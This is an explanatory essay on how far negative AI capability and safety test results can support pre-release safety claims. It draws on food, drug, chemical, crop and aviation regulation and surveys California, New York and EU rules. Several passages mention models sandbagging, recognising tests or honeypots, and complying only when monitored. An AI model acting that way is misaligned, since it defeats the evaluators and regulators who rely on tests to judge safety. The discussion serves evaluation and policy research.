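# Whether negative capability and safety evaluations can meet precautionary requirements to show safety before release

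## What it means to show safety before release

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some laws, bills and company policies tie release to evidence from such tests. A precautionary requirement holds back or restricts a product until there is adequate evidence that it is safe. The evidence developers offer is often a negative result, meaning that testers looked for a dangerous ability or behaviour and did not find it. Researchers disagree about how far negative results can satisfy a precautionary requirement.

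Suppose a developer has a new model that might help an unskilled person attack computer networks. The developer's testers give the model 520 hacking tasks, and it completes none. The developer sends this result to a regulator, which has to decide whether the model may go on sale.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe the routine behind such a submission. Developers list the ways a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, and try to get the model to perform them. If the model succeeds, they hold back the release or stop training until they have dealt with the risk. If it fails, they treat it as unlikely to be dangerous and therefore safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this last inference usually goes unstated.

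### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. In this process, called elicitation, testers rewrite prompts, supply tools, allow repeated attempts or train the model further on similar tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year of testing, describes several methods, from automatically graded question sets to studies comparing people who use a model with people who use an ordinary internet search.

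Most of these tests rely on a proxy task, which is safe and measurable and stands in for a dangerous one. Testers can't let an amateur build a bioweapon with a model's help, so they can instead check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. This example comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper.

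A safety evaluation tests how a model or its safeguards behave, for example whether the model refuses harmful requests. A model that refuses all 520 hacking tasks may still be able to do them, but this can be hard to detect because the tester gets no harmful answer in either case. A user who gets around the refusals can then use that ability. Evaluators who want to measure ability therefore often test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing.

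### Why success and failure carry different weight

If the model had completed one of the 520 tasks, the developer would know that it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on ability. Failure does not establish an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers elicited a model's best performance.

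GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a class of memory error, in a computer security test set called CyberSecEval 2. Researchers on a project named Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software. It exploited 71% of the errors on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Treating the original 5% as an upper limit would have understated the model's ability on this test by a factor of twenty.

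The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got from a model and what someone else could get from it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about ability that leaves out the elicitation method is only a claim about one test set-up. It cites work by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in which changing the elicitation affected scores much more than changing the model version did on some tasks that models carried out as agents.

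A capable model might fail a test for reasons other than weak elicitation. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists several, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A model might also have learned an aversion to harmful tasks, or might imitate human methods where another method would suit it better. Sandbagging is a more serious worry if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested.

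Safety evaluations have the same asymmetry. One harmful answer proves that a safeguard can fail, but a thousand refusals don't prove that it will hold against wording nobody has tried. Testers sometimes set up honeypots, situations in which a model would seem able to do harm unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a honeypot can expose a badly behaved model but cannot give robust evidence that a model is well behaved, since a sophisticated model might recognise the test.

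*Limitations*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes the problem as the difference between absence of evidence and evidence of absence. How strongly a negative result supports the absence of a danger depends on how likely the test was to reveal the danger if it was present, compared with how likely it was to raise an alarm if it was not.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives illustrative figures. Suppose a testing campaign draws harmful output from a high-risk model 90% of the time and from an acceptable model 10% of the time. The high-risk model then has a 10% chance of producing no harmful output and the acceptable model has a 90% chance, so a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the two rates are 90% and 85%, it multiplies them by only 1.5. If the rates are equal, a clean result is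 no evidence at all. "We found no evidence of danger" would be an accurate report in all three cases, but it would be real evidence of no danger only in the first.

To estimate the first of those rates, testers need a positive control, which is a model known to have the ability the test is meant to detect. Developers routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none publish the detection rate.

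A negative result can still be strong evidence where the harm would be common. If a high-risk model would answer 1% of prompts harmfully and an acceptable one 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers shifts the odds toward the acceptable model by a factor of about 14. If the rates were instead 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, a clean run of the same length would shift the odds by less than 3%. Kaur concludes that for common harms a clean run can outweigh a single observed failure. This weakens the asymmetry between positive and negative results less than it seems to, because even one failure in 520 prompts is reassuring about the rate when the high-risk model should have produced about five. Kaur agrees that a reproduced success is powerful evidence that a model can produce an output under some procedure, and that a negative result is close to no evidence that it can't.

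Redwood Research, an AI safety group, is more hopeful about upper bounds. It sees the purpose of a capability evaluation as finding a number that a model's score on some measure of risk will not exceed in a particular deployment. For misuse by people, this means comparing the evaluators' labour and skill with those of likely attackers. A hundred full-time contractors outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are probably more skilled, so the terrorists probably cannot get anything out of the model that the contractors could not. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle, provided that evaluators outperform attackers, but they think current evaluations fall well short of that condition. They reject the reasoning for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester found.

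### Burden of proof and standard of proof

How the regulator responds to the 520 failures depends partly on the rule it applies. The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is missing. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be.

If the regulator carries the burden of proof, the 520 failures may be enough to allow release, because the regulator has no evidence of danger and so no ground for blocking the model. If the developer carries it, the failures help only to the extent that they are evidence of no danger. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that a bill Anthropic proposed in the United States in October 2026 would let the government block a model if it finds that the model imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. Under a test of that kind,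 a model can be released unless the government makes such a finding. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that senators were discussing a different idea a month earlier, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That puts a burden on the developer, but only to prove that its own conduct is reasonable, not that the model is safe.

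Who should bear the burden of proof for AI is a separate dispute. If developers bore it, they would have to show safety up to some threshold, instead of opponents having to show harm up to some threshold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats the idea that this demands certainty as a common misconception. Regulators of drugs and aircraft have long had to set such thresholds.

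Kaur derives a threshold for release by comparing the loss from false certification, which means clearing a model that has the hazard, with the loss from delaying a model that does not. The regulator should allow release only if the probability of the hazard, multiplied by the loss from false certification, is no greater than the probability of no hazard multiplied by the loss from delay. If false certification is a hundred times as harmful as delay, the odds that the model is hazardous must be no higher than 1 to 100. A regulator that starts from even odds therefore needs evidence strong enough to lower them a hundredfold.

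Precautionary principles tend to lean the same way. Scientists usually take most care to avoid reporting an effect that does not exist, whereas for a regulator the worse error is often to believe that a dangerous substance is safe. Any statistical standard leaves some chance of that error. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems, asks regulators and legal frameworks to accommodate that chance openly. The certificate can also lead to the opposite error, because its bounds are so conservative that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that were safe enough.

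### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known statements of precaution come from environmental policy. In the weak form, uncertainty does not bar action. The standard example is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, it bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, this would allow the regulator to restrict the hacking model despite its clean tests, but it would not require the developer to prove anything before release.

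The strong form keeps a product off the market until someone has shown it to be safe. Under the *World Charter for Nature* (1982), those who propose a risky activity must demonstrate that its expected benefits outweigh the potential damage to nature, and the activity should not proceed if they do not fully understand its possible adverse effects. Few new technologies could meet that standard if it were read literally. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity but does not specify the standard of proof.

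Critics object to both the weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle. They argue that the weak form is trivial, since no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions. They call the strong form incoherent because precautions carry their own risks, so the principle would forbid the steps it recommends. For instance, withholding a model that can find security flaws might deny software maintainers a tool for repairing them. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls this pair of criticisms the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*.

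One common reply is to apply the principle only to threats supported by a minimum level of evidence. Steel finds this inadequate because the harms of a precaution can meet the same standard. He sees more promise in proportionality, which has two parts. The version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution, and the regulator should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. A regulator could then choose an option between full release and prohibition, such as access for selected customers or release with monitoring.

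### From a negative result to a release decision

Whichever rule applies, a developer that relies on the 520 failures has to justify five inferences: from the test sample to a failure rate, from failed attempts to a missing ability, from the tested model to the model as later used, from proxy tasks to real harm, and from the remaining risk to whether the requirement is met. Strong support for one inference does not make up for weak support for another. For example, running ten thousand more hacking tasks would give a more precise failure rate but would not show whether the tasks resemble a real attack.

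A model that completes none of 520 hacking tasks may still have a success rate above zero. If the tasks are independent, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the model's true success rate on tasks of that kind is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, by Kaur's calculation. A model that succeeds once in every thousand tries would still fail all 520 tasks 59% of the time. Tasks written from a handful of templates are not independent, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent tasks.

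A low success rate on a test shows that a model lacks an ability only if the elicitation was good enough and the model was not sandbagging. The AI Security Institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match the best performance a well-motivated actor could get from a model.

A model that lacks an ability when tested may gain it later, because developers update their models and connect them to new tools, and outsiders publish better software for running them. Redwood Research therefore limits its main argument to deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. For deployments that change, it proposes repeating the tests as methods improve. Repeated testing works as long as the model stays on the developer's secure servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result, but it offers much less protection once outsiders hold a copy.

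Barnett and Thiergart observe that a model's failure at a proxy task shows that it cannot do the dangerous task only if success at the proxy is necessary for the dangerous task. This condition fails if the model can cause the same harm by an unexpected route. The testers must also have thought of the relevant harms. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that proxy performance does not always predict what happens when people make real decisions with an AI system. It proposes that before researchers extend a finding to a more distant task, they should check that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks held out of the analysis.

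Some risk will remain, and the developer has to compare it with what the rule requires. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer of the hacking model is making an inability argument, a safety case based on the claim that the model cannot cause the harm even without safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds on capability and allowing for uncertainty with a conservative safety margin, the distance between the level at which testers raise an alarm and the level judged dangerous. If the 520 tasks were far easier than a real attack, failing them leaves a wide margin for weak elicitation and later improvements, but if they were about as hard, a small elicitation gap could make the conclusion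 wrong.

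## What other fields accept as evidence of safety

Regulators of food, medicines, chemicals, crops and aircraft have had to decide when negative test results are enough to let a product onto the market. They rarely accept a bare report that testers found no harm. Most of their rules specify how large a harm the tests must rule out, or what else a company must supply when tests cannot rule it out.

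Since 1938, American law has required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The law followed the deaths of more than 100 people from a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep infections, which the S.E. Massengill Company began selling in 1937. The company's laboratory had cleared the product for flavour, appearance and fragrance but had not tested it for toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a deadly compound found in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval system for advanced AI, recounts the case and the resulting law.

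### Food additives

In the United States, a food additive counts as safe if competent scientists are reasonably certain that it is not harmful under the conditions of its intended use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Food Additives* (1977) gives this definition and states that science cannot establish with complete certainty that any substance is absolutely harmless. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new additive has to supply the evidence, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether it is enough.

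Much of that evidence comes from feeding the additive to animals. The company looks for the highest dose that causes them no harm. Under *Safety factors to be considered* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA normally allows people no more than one hundredth of that dose. Toxicologists usually explain the 100 as a factor of ten for differences between animals and people, times another ten for differences among people. A company can ask for a different factor if it has evidence to justify one.

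Suppose a company feeds rats 100, 500 or 2,500 milligrams of a new sweetener per kilogram of body weight each day. The rats on the highest dose develop liver damage and the others stay healthy. The highest tested dose that caused no harm is 500 milligrams per kilogram, so the limit for people is a hundredth of that, or 5 milligrams per kilogram. A person weighing 60 kilograms could consume 300 milligrams a day, which is the amount in a litre and a half of a drink that contains 200 milligrams per litre. The FDA also has to consider the rest of the diet. If the same person already gets 100 milligrams a day of a related and equally potent substance, only a litre of the drink fits within the limit.

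The healthy rats on 500 milligrams are good evidence of safety partly because the rats on 2,500 milligrams developed liver damage. The high-dose group works as a positive control, showing that the study could detect that harm. The safety factor then allows for what the study did not measure, such as whether people are more sensitive than rats.

### Diabetes drugs

The FDA approves many drugs for type 2 diabetes because they lower blood sugar, which is a proxy for the patient's health. A drug could lower blood sugar and still cause heart attacks, and heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) recommended that companies show that a new drug would not unacceptably raise cardiovascular risk.

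The FDA's standard limited the ratio of the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients on the new drug to the rate in a comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Because any trial gives only an estimate, the limit applied to the upper bound of the ratio's 95% confidence interval, which had to be below 1.8 before approval. If the bound fell between 1.3 and 1.8 and the drug's benefits justified approval, the company generally had to run another trial after the drug went on sale to show that the bound was below 1.3.

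Three trials could all find exactly the same number of events in two groups of equal size and still lead to different decisions:

| Events on the drug and in the comparison group | Estimated ratio | Approximate upper bound | Consequence under the 2008 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 1.0 | 1.86 | Not enough evidence for approval |
| 60 and 60 | 1.0 | 1.43 | Approval possible, with a further trial |
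| 300 and 300 | 1.0 | 1.17 | Generally no further trial |

A company could not pass by running a trial too small to detect harm. The FDA also advised companies to enrol patients at higher risk, including elderly people and those with advanced disease or damaged kidneys, because they would have enough events for a meaningful estimate and would probably take the drug once it was on sale. An independent committee was to judge which events counted, without knowing which patients had received the drug. The FDA added that an estimated ratio of 1.5, for example, would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was under 1.8.

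The FDA withdrew this guidance in March 2020. Its draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) cites the results of the large heart trials completed by then as the reason. None had found an increased risk of events caused by blocked arteries, and some had found a reduced risk. The FDA approved two of the drugs, Jardiance and Victoza, to reduce the risk of cardiovascular death, according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*.

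In place of the uniform bounds, the 2020 draft recommends minimum levels of patient exposure. Final-stage trials should cover at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug, with at least 1,500 patients taking it for a year and at least 500 for two years. The draft also recommends minimum numbers of older patients and of patients with kidney or heart disease. If a specific concern arises before approval, the company may still have to collect enough events to rule out a meaningful degree of risk. The FDA could relax its general demand because a series of trials that could have detected the harm had shown no sign of it.

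### Chemicals and pesticides

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, 2006), makes companies responsible for ensuring that the substances they make, sell or use do not harm health or the environment. It names the precautionary principle as the basis for its provisions. Article 5, *No data, no market*, bars companies from making or selling a substance in the EU until they have registered it, where registration is required.

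The standard data requirements start at one tonne of a substance a year and become more demanding at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tonnage is a rough measure of how many people and how much of the environment a substance might reach, so the law requires more evidence where a mistake would have wider effects.

The rule is less strict than the slogan, because a company can register a substance by supplying the required information, without an authority having found the substance safe. Authorities can examine the file afterwards, restrict the substance, or add it to a list of substances that companies may use only with specific authorisation.

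REACH also treats positive and negative results differently. Under the original text of its Annex XI, a company could rely on a suitable test on cells or tissue to conclude that a substance had a dangerous property. If the test did not find the property, the company generally had to confirm the negative result with the standard test. It could skip the standard test if, among other conditions, a validation study had established that the cell or tissue test was scientifically sound.

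The EU requires more of pesticide makers, who must show that a product has no harmful effect on human or animal health and no unacceptable effect on the environment. Twenty-one people who thought even this was too weak entered shops in the French department of Ariège in 2016 and damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate. They invoked the precautionary principle at their trial, and the French court asked the European Court of Justice whether the EU's pesticide law complied with it, given that companies test their own products. In *Case C-616/17* (2019), the European Court found nothing that made the law invalid.

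That law requires the authorities to make an independent assessment and the company to add relevant peer-reviewed studies from the previous ten years to its own results. Laboratory methods for measuring pesticide residues must also be sensitive enough to detect them at the levels of concern. A published detection rate would serve the same purpose for an AI evaluation.

The "no harmful effect" standard is also not absolute. Authorities can approve a substance if, based on current scientific knowledge, they can expect products containing it to meet the requirements under realistic conditions of use. They can review the approval at any time if new evidence appears.

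### Genetically modified crops

A company that wants to sell food from a genetically modified crop in the EU grows the crop in field trials and compares its nutrients, natural toxins and other characteristics with those of ordinary crops. A standard significance test assumes that the crops do not differ, and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough. This rewards poor trials, because a small or noisy trial is less likely to detect a real difference.

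The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) dealt with this problem in its *Guidance for risk assessment of food and feed from genetically modified plants* (2011). Companies still test for differences, but they must also run an equivalence test, which assumes that the modified crop falls outside the normal range until the company supplies enough data to reject that assumption. EFSA bases the limits of the range on natural variation among ordinary commercial varieties, which people already eat safely.

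Suppose the limits for some nutrient are 10 and 14 milligrams per kilogram, and the modified crop contains 12 on average. If the confidence interval around that average runs from 11 to 13, the company has shown equivalence. If the trial was so small that the interval runs from 9 to 15, the company has not shown equivalence, even though the average is the same, so it gains nothing from having too little data. The wider interval does not prove that the crop is abnormal, and EFSA would look further before reaching a conclusion.

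Equivalence covers only the characteristics the company measured. EFSA therefore also expects an analysis of the inserted DNA and studies of whether any new protein is toxic or likely to cause allergies. EU rules adopted in 2013 added a 90-day feeding trial in rats.

### Aircraft software

Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or roughly 114,000 years of flight. Two 1993 papers explained why testing cannot show that software meets this standard: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini.

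Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that has run without failing, and whose engineers have no strong evidence of its reliability beyond the test itself. If it has run for *t* hours, the probability that it will run for another *x* hours without failing is *t* / (*t* + *x*). A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for 10,000 more. Its chance of failing in the next hour is about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times worse than the standard of one in a billion. This chance falls only in proportion to the hours of testing, so engineers would need about a billion hours of failure-free running to show that the program meets the standard.

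Engineers might get around the problem by having separate teams write several versions of the program, so that the aircraft is in danger only if the versions fail together. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers cannot simply assume independence. In earlier experiments, programmers working separately had written programs that failed on the same inputs. Measuring how often two versions fail together would take as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

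Certifiers rely instead on evidence about how the company developed the software. The main industry standard, DO-178, assigns software to a level according to how serious its failure would be. At the highest level, the developer has to trace every requirement through to the code and the tests, have much of the work checked independently, and show that the tests exercised the code's logic thoroughly. Certifiers accept this process as grounds for confidence, although it does not produce a numerical failure rate and nobody can verify in advance that the software will fail no more than once in a billion hours.

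Nuclear regulators also have to assess events too rare to observe. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which argues that AI developers should have to prove that their risks are acceptably low, notes that a reactor's designers must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The designers calculate this frequency from the ways pumps, valves and other parts can fail, which requires a detailed understanding of how the plant works.

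### How the EU courts limit precaution

The precautionary principle entered the EU treaties in 1992 as a basis for environmental policy, and the courts later applied it to public health. It still has no universally accepted definition, as Janssen and van Asselt note, so judges have had to work out much of its practical meaning. In cases about mad cow disease, they allowed authorities to act before the reality and seriousness of a risk were fully apparent. The Pfizer Animal Health judgment of September 2002 set out the conditions for such action in more detail.

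For many years, farmers added low doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, so that doctors could no longer treat certain infections. In December 1998 the Council of the EU banned four of these additives, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced.

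*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) shows that the evidence was incomplete. A Danish laboratory had warned that antibiotic resistance could spread from animals to people, but accepted that there was no acute threat in Denmark, where doctors did not yet use that family of antibiotics. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Before attempting a full risk assessment, the committee wanted figures on how much resistance livestock passed on. When Denmark submitted a new study on live rats, the committee replied that the study added nothing new.

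Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban, arguing that the Council had in effect demanded zero risk. The court agreed that an authority may not do this, since nobody can prove scientifically that an antibiotic in feed poses no present or future risk. It also ruled out acting on a purely hypothetical risk, one based on conjecture without scientific support. An authority may act without conclusive proof that a risk is real, but it needs as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, with enough evidence to show that there is a risk and that it exceeds the level society should accept.

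The court found that the Council had met this standard, and upheld the ban. The Council could cite several studies linking the additives to resistance in people, as well as resistance that doctors and scientists had observed around the world. It did not have to follow its scientific committee's advice, because elected and accountable institutions decide how much risk is acceptable. But to depart from that advice, it had to examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially, including the committee's reasoning, according to the court's press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted in *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (2002).

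A company cannot defeat a ban of this kind simply by showing that experts found too little evidence of harm. The scientific committee took that position on virginiamycin, and Pfizer still lost. But the authority needs some positive scientific reason to suspect the product. In a parallel case about bacitracin zinc, another banned additive, the court accepted evidence about related antibiotics, even though the committee had given no opinion on bacitracin zinc itself. By analogy, a regulator might be able to restrict an AI model that failed all its hacking tasks if closely related models had succeeded at similar ones. Its case would be weaker if it could argue only that someone might one day find a way to misuse the model.

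Some lawyers think the courts' approach suits the precautionary principle badly. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* describes the test for challenges to regulatory acts as a quantitative threshold. It accepts that this test is legally sound, but argues that it cannot do justice to the true nature of precaution. The objection is strongest when scientists cannot say how likely a harm is, because it is then hard to tell whether the risk has crossed any threshold.

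The Pfizer limits apply to an authority that invokes precaution against a product. Lawmakers can put the burden of proof on companies by requiring approval before sale, as they did for pesticides. The Court of First Instance noted that zero-risk reasoning was even less appropriate for feed additives because they already needed prior authorisation, which is one way to apply the precautionary principle.

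### Irreversible harm

Antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible, which helped the Council's case. Pfizer had argued that doctors rarely used the related antibiotics and could turn to newer ones if resistance appeared. The court replied that the institutions could choose to preserve as many effective antibiotics as possible. According to a press release from the European Court of Justice, the president of the same court had already refused in 1999 to suspend the ban while the case continued. He reasoned that a transfer of resistance could not be ruled out and would have very serious consequences.

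The argument for reversing the burden of proof in such cases is that the first clear evidence of permanent harm may arrive when nothing can undo the damage. If the harm is reversible, a regulator can allow a product, watch for trouble and withdraw it. But when the harm is permanent, letting the company sell until somebody proves harm would protect nobody from the first failure.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply this reasoning to the risk of human extinction from AI. They acknowledge that scientists disagree on the probability, but note that most put it above zero. Given the size of the harm, they argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk without waiting for certainty.

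A probability above zero would not be enough under the Pfizer judgment. The court required scientific support for the risk because almost any activity could conceivably lead to disaster. The seriousness of a harm can justify acting on weaker evidence, but that evidence must still concern the product or others like it. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that the worry is not fringe, but it is not the kind of risk assessment the court had in mind. An obligation on states to reduce a risk also differs from a burden on developers to prove safety, since a state could meet its obligation by other means, such as security rules or monitoring.

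### Comparing these products with AI models

Food and drug regulators can test a high dose and infer that lower doses are probably safe, because harm usually falls with the dose. If 500 milligrams of an additive does no harm, 5 milligrams is very unlikely to. General-purpose AI models have no clear equivalent of a dose. *Certified Safe* would require approval for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, a threshold that resembles REACH's tonnage bands. Training computation roughly indicates how capable a model may be, but it doesn't show how much use is safe. *Certified Safe* says one of its main difficulties is that the threshold may not separate safe models from dangerous ones.

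The factor of 100 is hard to apply to AI evaluations because they have no dose. The developer of the hacking model could claim a success rate below 0.57%. If a regulator multiplied this by 100 to allow for weak elicitation and later improvements, the upper bound would be 57%, which is not reassuring. The choice of 100 would also be arbitrary, because AI evaluators have only scattered measurements of elicitation gaps, whereas toxicologists have long experience of comparing animals with people.

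Understanding why a system behaves as it does helps regulators judge how it will behave in conditions that were not tested. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after hot gas leaked past a seal. Earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals, but Feynman argued that this did not guarantee the safety of the next flight unless engineers completely understood the damage. The paper proposes that AI developers show some understanding of what happens inside a model. In one suggested test, developers would be given models that have learned to produce identical answers for different reasons. Some, for example, would follow instructions only when they detect monitoring. Developers would have to tell the models apart by their internal workings alone. In 2024, the paper found no research into models' internal workings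 that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

Aircraft engineers can trace a requirement to particular lines of code and check what those lines do, but AI developers cannot do this with the billions of numerical values that a model acquires in training. A model that can detect when it is being tested might also behave differently during the test. Safety factors from toxicology don't allow for this, because a chemical does not react differently just because it is in a laboratory.

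Most of these regimes judge a product for a defined use. The FDA assesses whether an additive is harmless under its intended conditions, and EU authorities assess a pesticide for one or more representative uses, assuming that farmers follow good practice. But the developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of its uses, and the misuse that worries regulators most comes from people who ignore instructions. Developers can limit a model to certain customers or tasks, and the narrower the use, the more the release decision resembles approving a drug for a particular illness.

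An approved substance also stays the same, although knowledge about it may change. The FDA revoked a large class of its informal opinion letters on food additives because it no longer had copies of many of them and so could not re-examine the substances in light of current science. AI models change more often and can be harder to recall. Government inspectors recovered 234 gallons of the poisonous sulfanilamide in 1937, but a developer cannot retrieve copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

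The design of the trials transfers more easily than the limits and safety factors do. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives novices little help with a dangerous task. It compares 30 novices who use the model with 30 who use only the internet, on a safe proxy task, and six people in each group succeed. The study would find no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20 percentage points fewer successes with the model to 20 points more. If the regulator had set a limit in advance, as EFSA and the FDA do, and allowed an increase of at most 10 points, the developer would not have met the standard. With the same success rates, it would need about 125 people in each group to do so.

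The FDA's two-stage approach could also work for AI harms that are common and limited. The agency could accept an upper bound of 1.8 before approval because a later trial would count heart attacks among patients, and because it could take a dangerous drug off the market. A developer could likewise release a model with a loose bound on, say, the rate of harmful medical advice, and tighten the bound with data from its use. This does not work for an attack that might happen once and kill thousands of people, since there would be no smaller events to count. The developer would then have to offer evidence about how it built and controls the model, much as makers of aircraft software do. Decades of flight records support relying on that kind of evidence in aviation, but general-purpose AI has no comparable record.

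## What AI laws and bills ask developers to show

Laws on advanced AI can require a developer to publish its safety procedures, judge a model against a standard of acceptable risk, let outsiders check its work, or get permission before release. Missing evidence automatically keeps a model off the market only if the developer needs permission. As of early December 2026, no US state or federal statute required permission to release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Several proposals in Congress would let the government stop a release, and the White House has been clearing some releases without a statute.

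### Publishing a safety framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sets the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do if it could. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

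Under SB 53, each company chooses its own thresholds and describes how test results affect its release decisions. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The developer of the hacking model could meet these duties by reporting its 520 failures accurately. The law does not require a positive control, a detection rate or any particular method of elicitation.

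Missing evidence does not by itself stop a release under SB 53. But a company that skips tests it promised in its framework breaks the law, which gives companies a reason to promise little. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that ran weak tests could safely say it found no sign of danger, but would take a legal risk by saying the tests had ruled danger out. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

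California legislators had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then convened a working group of AI experts, and SB 53 drew on the group's "trust, but verify" approach, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

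New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. The version that legislators passed in 2025 prohibited releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Even the original version would not have blocked a model merely because evidence of safety was missing, since the state would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable.

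New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 520 failures would satisfy the act under much the same conditions as in California, and missing evidence would not block release.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, in which governments require companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. Such laws give outsiders material to criticise a developer's tests, but they let the developer decide how strong those tests must be.

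### Judging whether the risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks of large-scale harm. A developer can show that it complies by following the Safety and Security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance another way. The chapter's introductory recitals acknowledge the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that existing scientific data are too limited to assess completely.

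The code requires the developer to define measurable tiers of capability for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. The tiers for each risk must include at least one that the developer's model has not reached. The code sets no numerical level of acceptable risk, but the developer has to justify why its use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

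A model that scores just below a tier does not automatically pass, because the developer must add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model's abilities, and safeguards that people might get around. Suppose a developer places its cyberattack tier at a 50% success rate on a set of expert hacking tasks. If it expects better tools to raise a model's score by a factor of 1.5, it should set its alert threshold at about 33%. The Naptime researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score about fourteenfold. To allow for a gain that large, the developer would have to set the threshold at about 3.5%. The code lets the developer choose the size of the margin but requires it to explain the choice.

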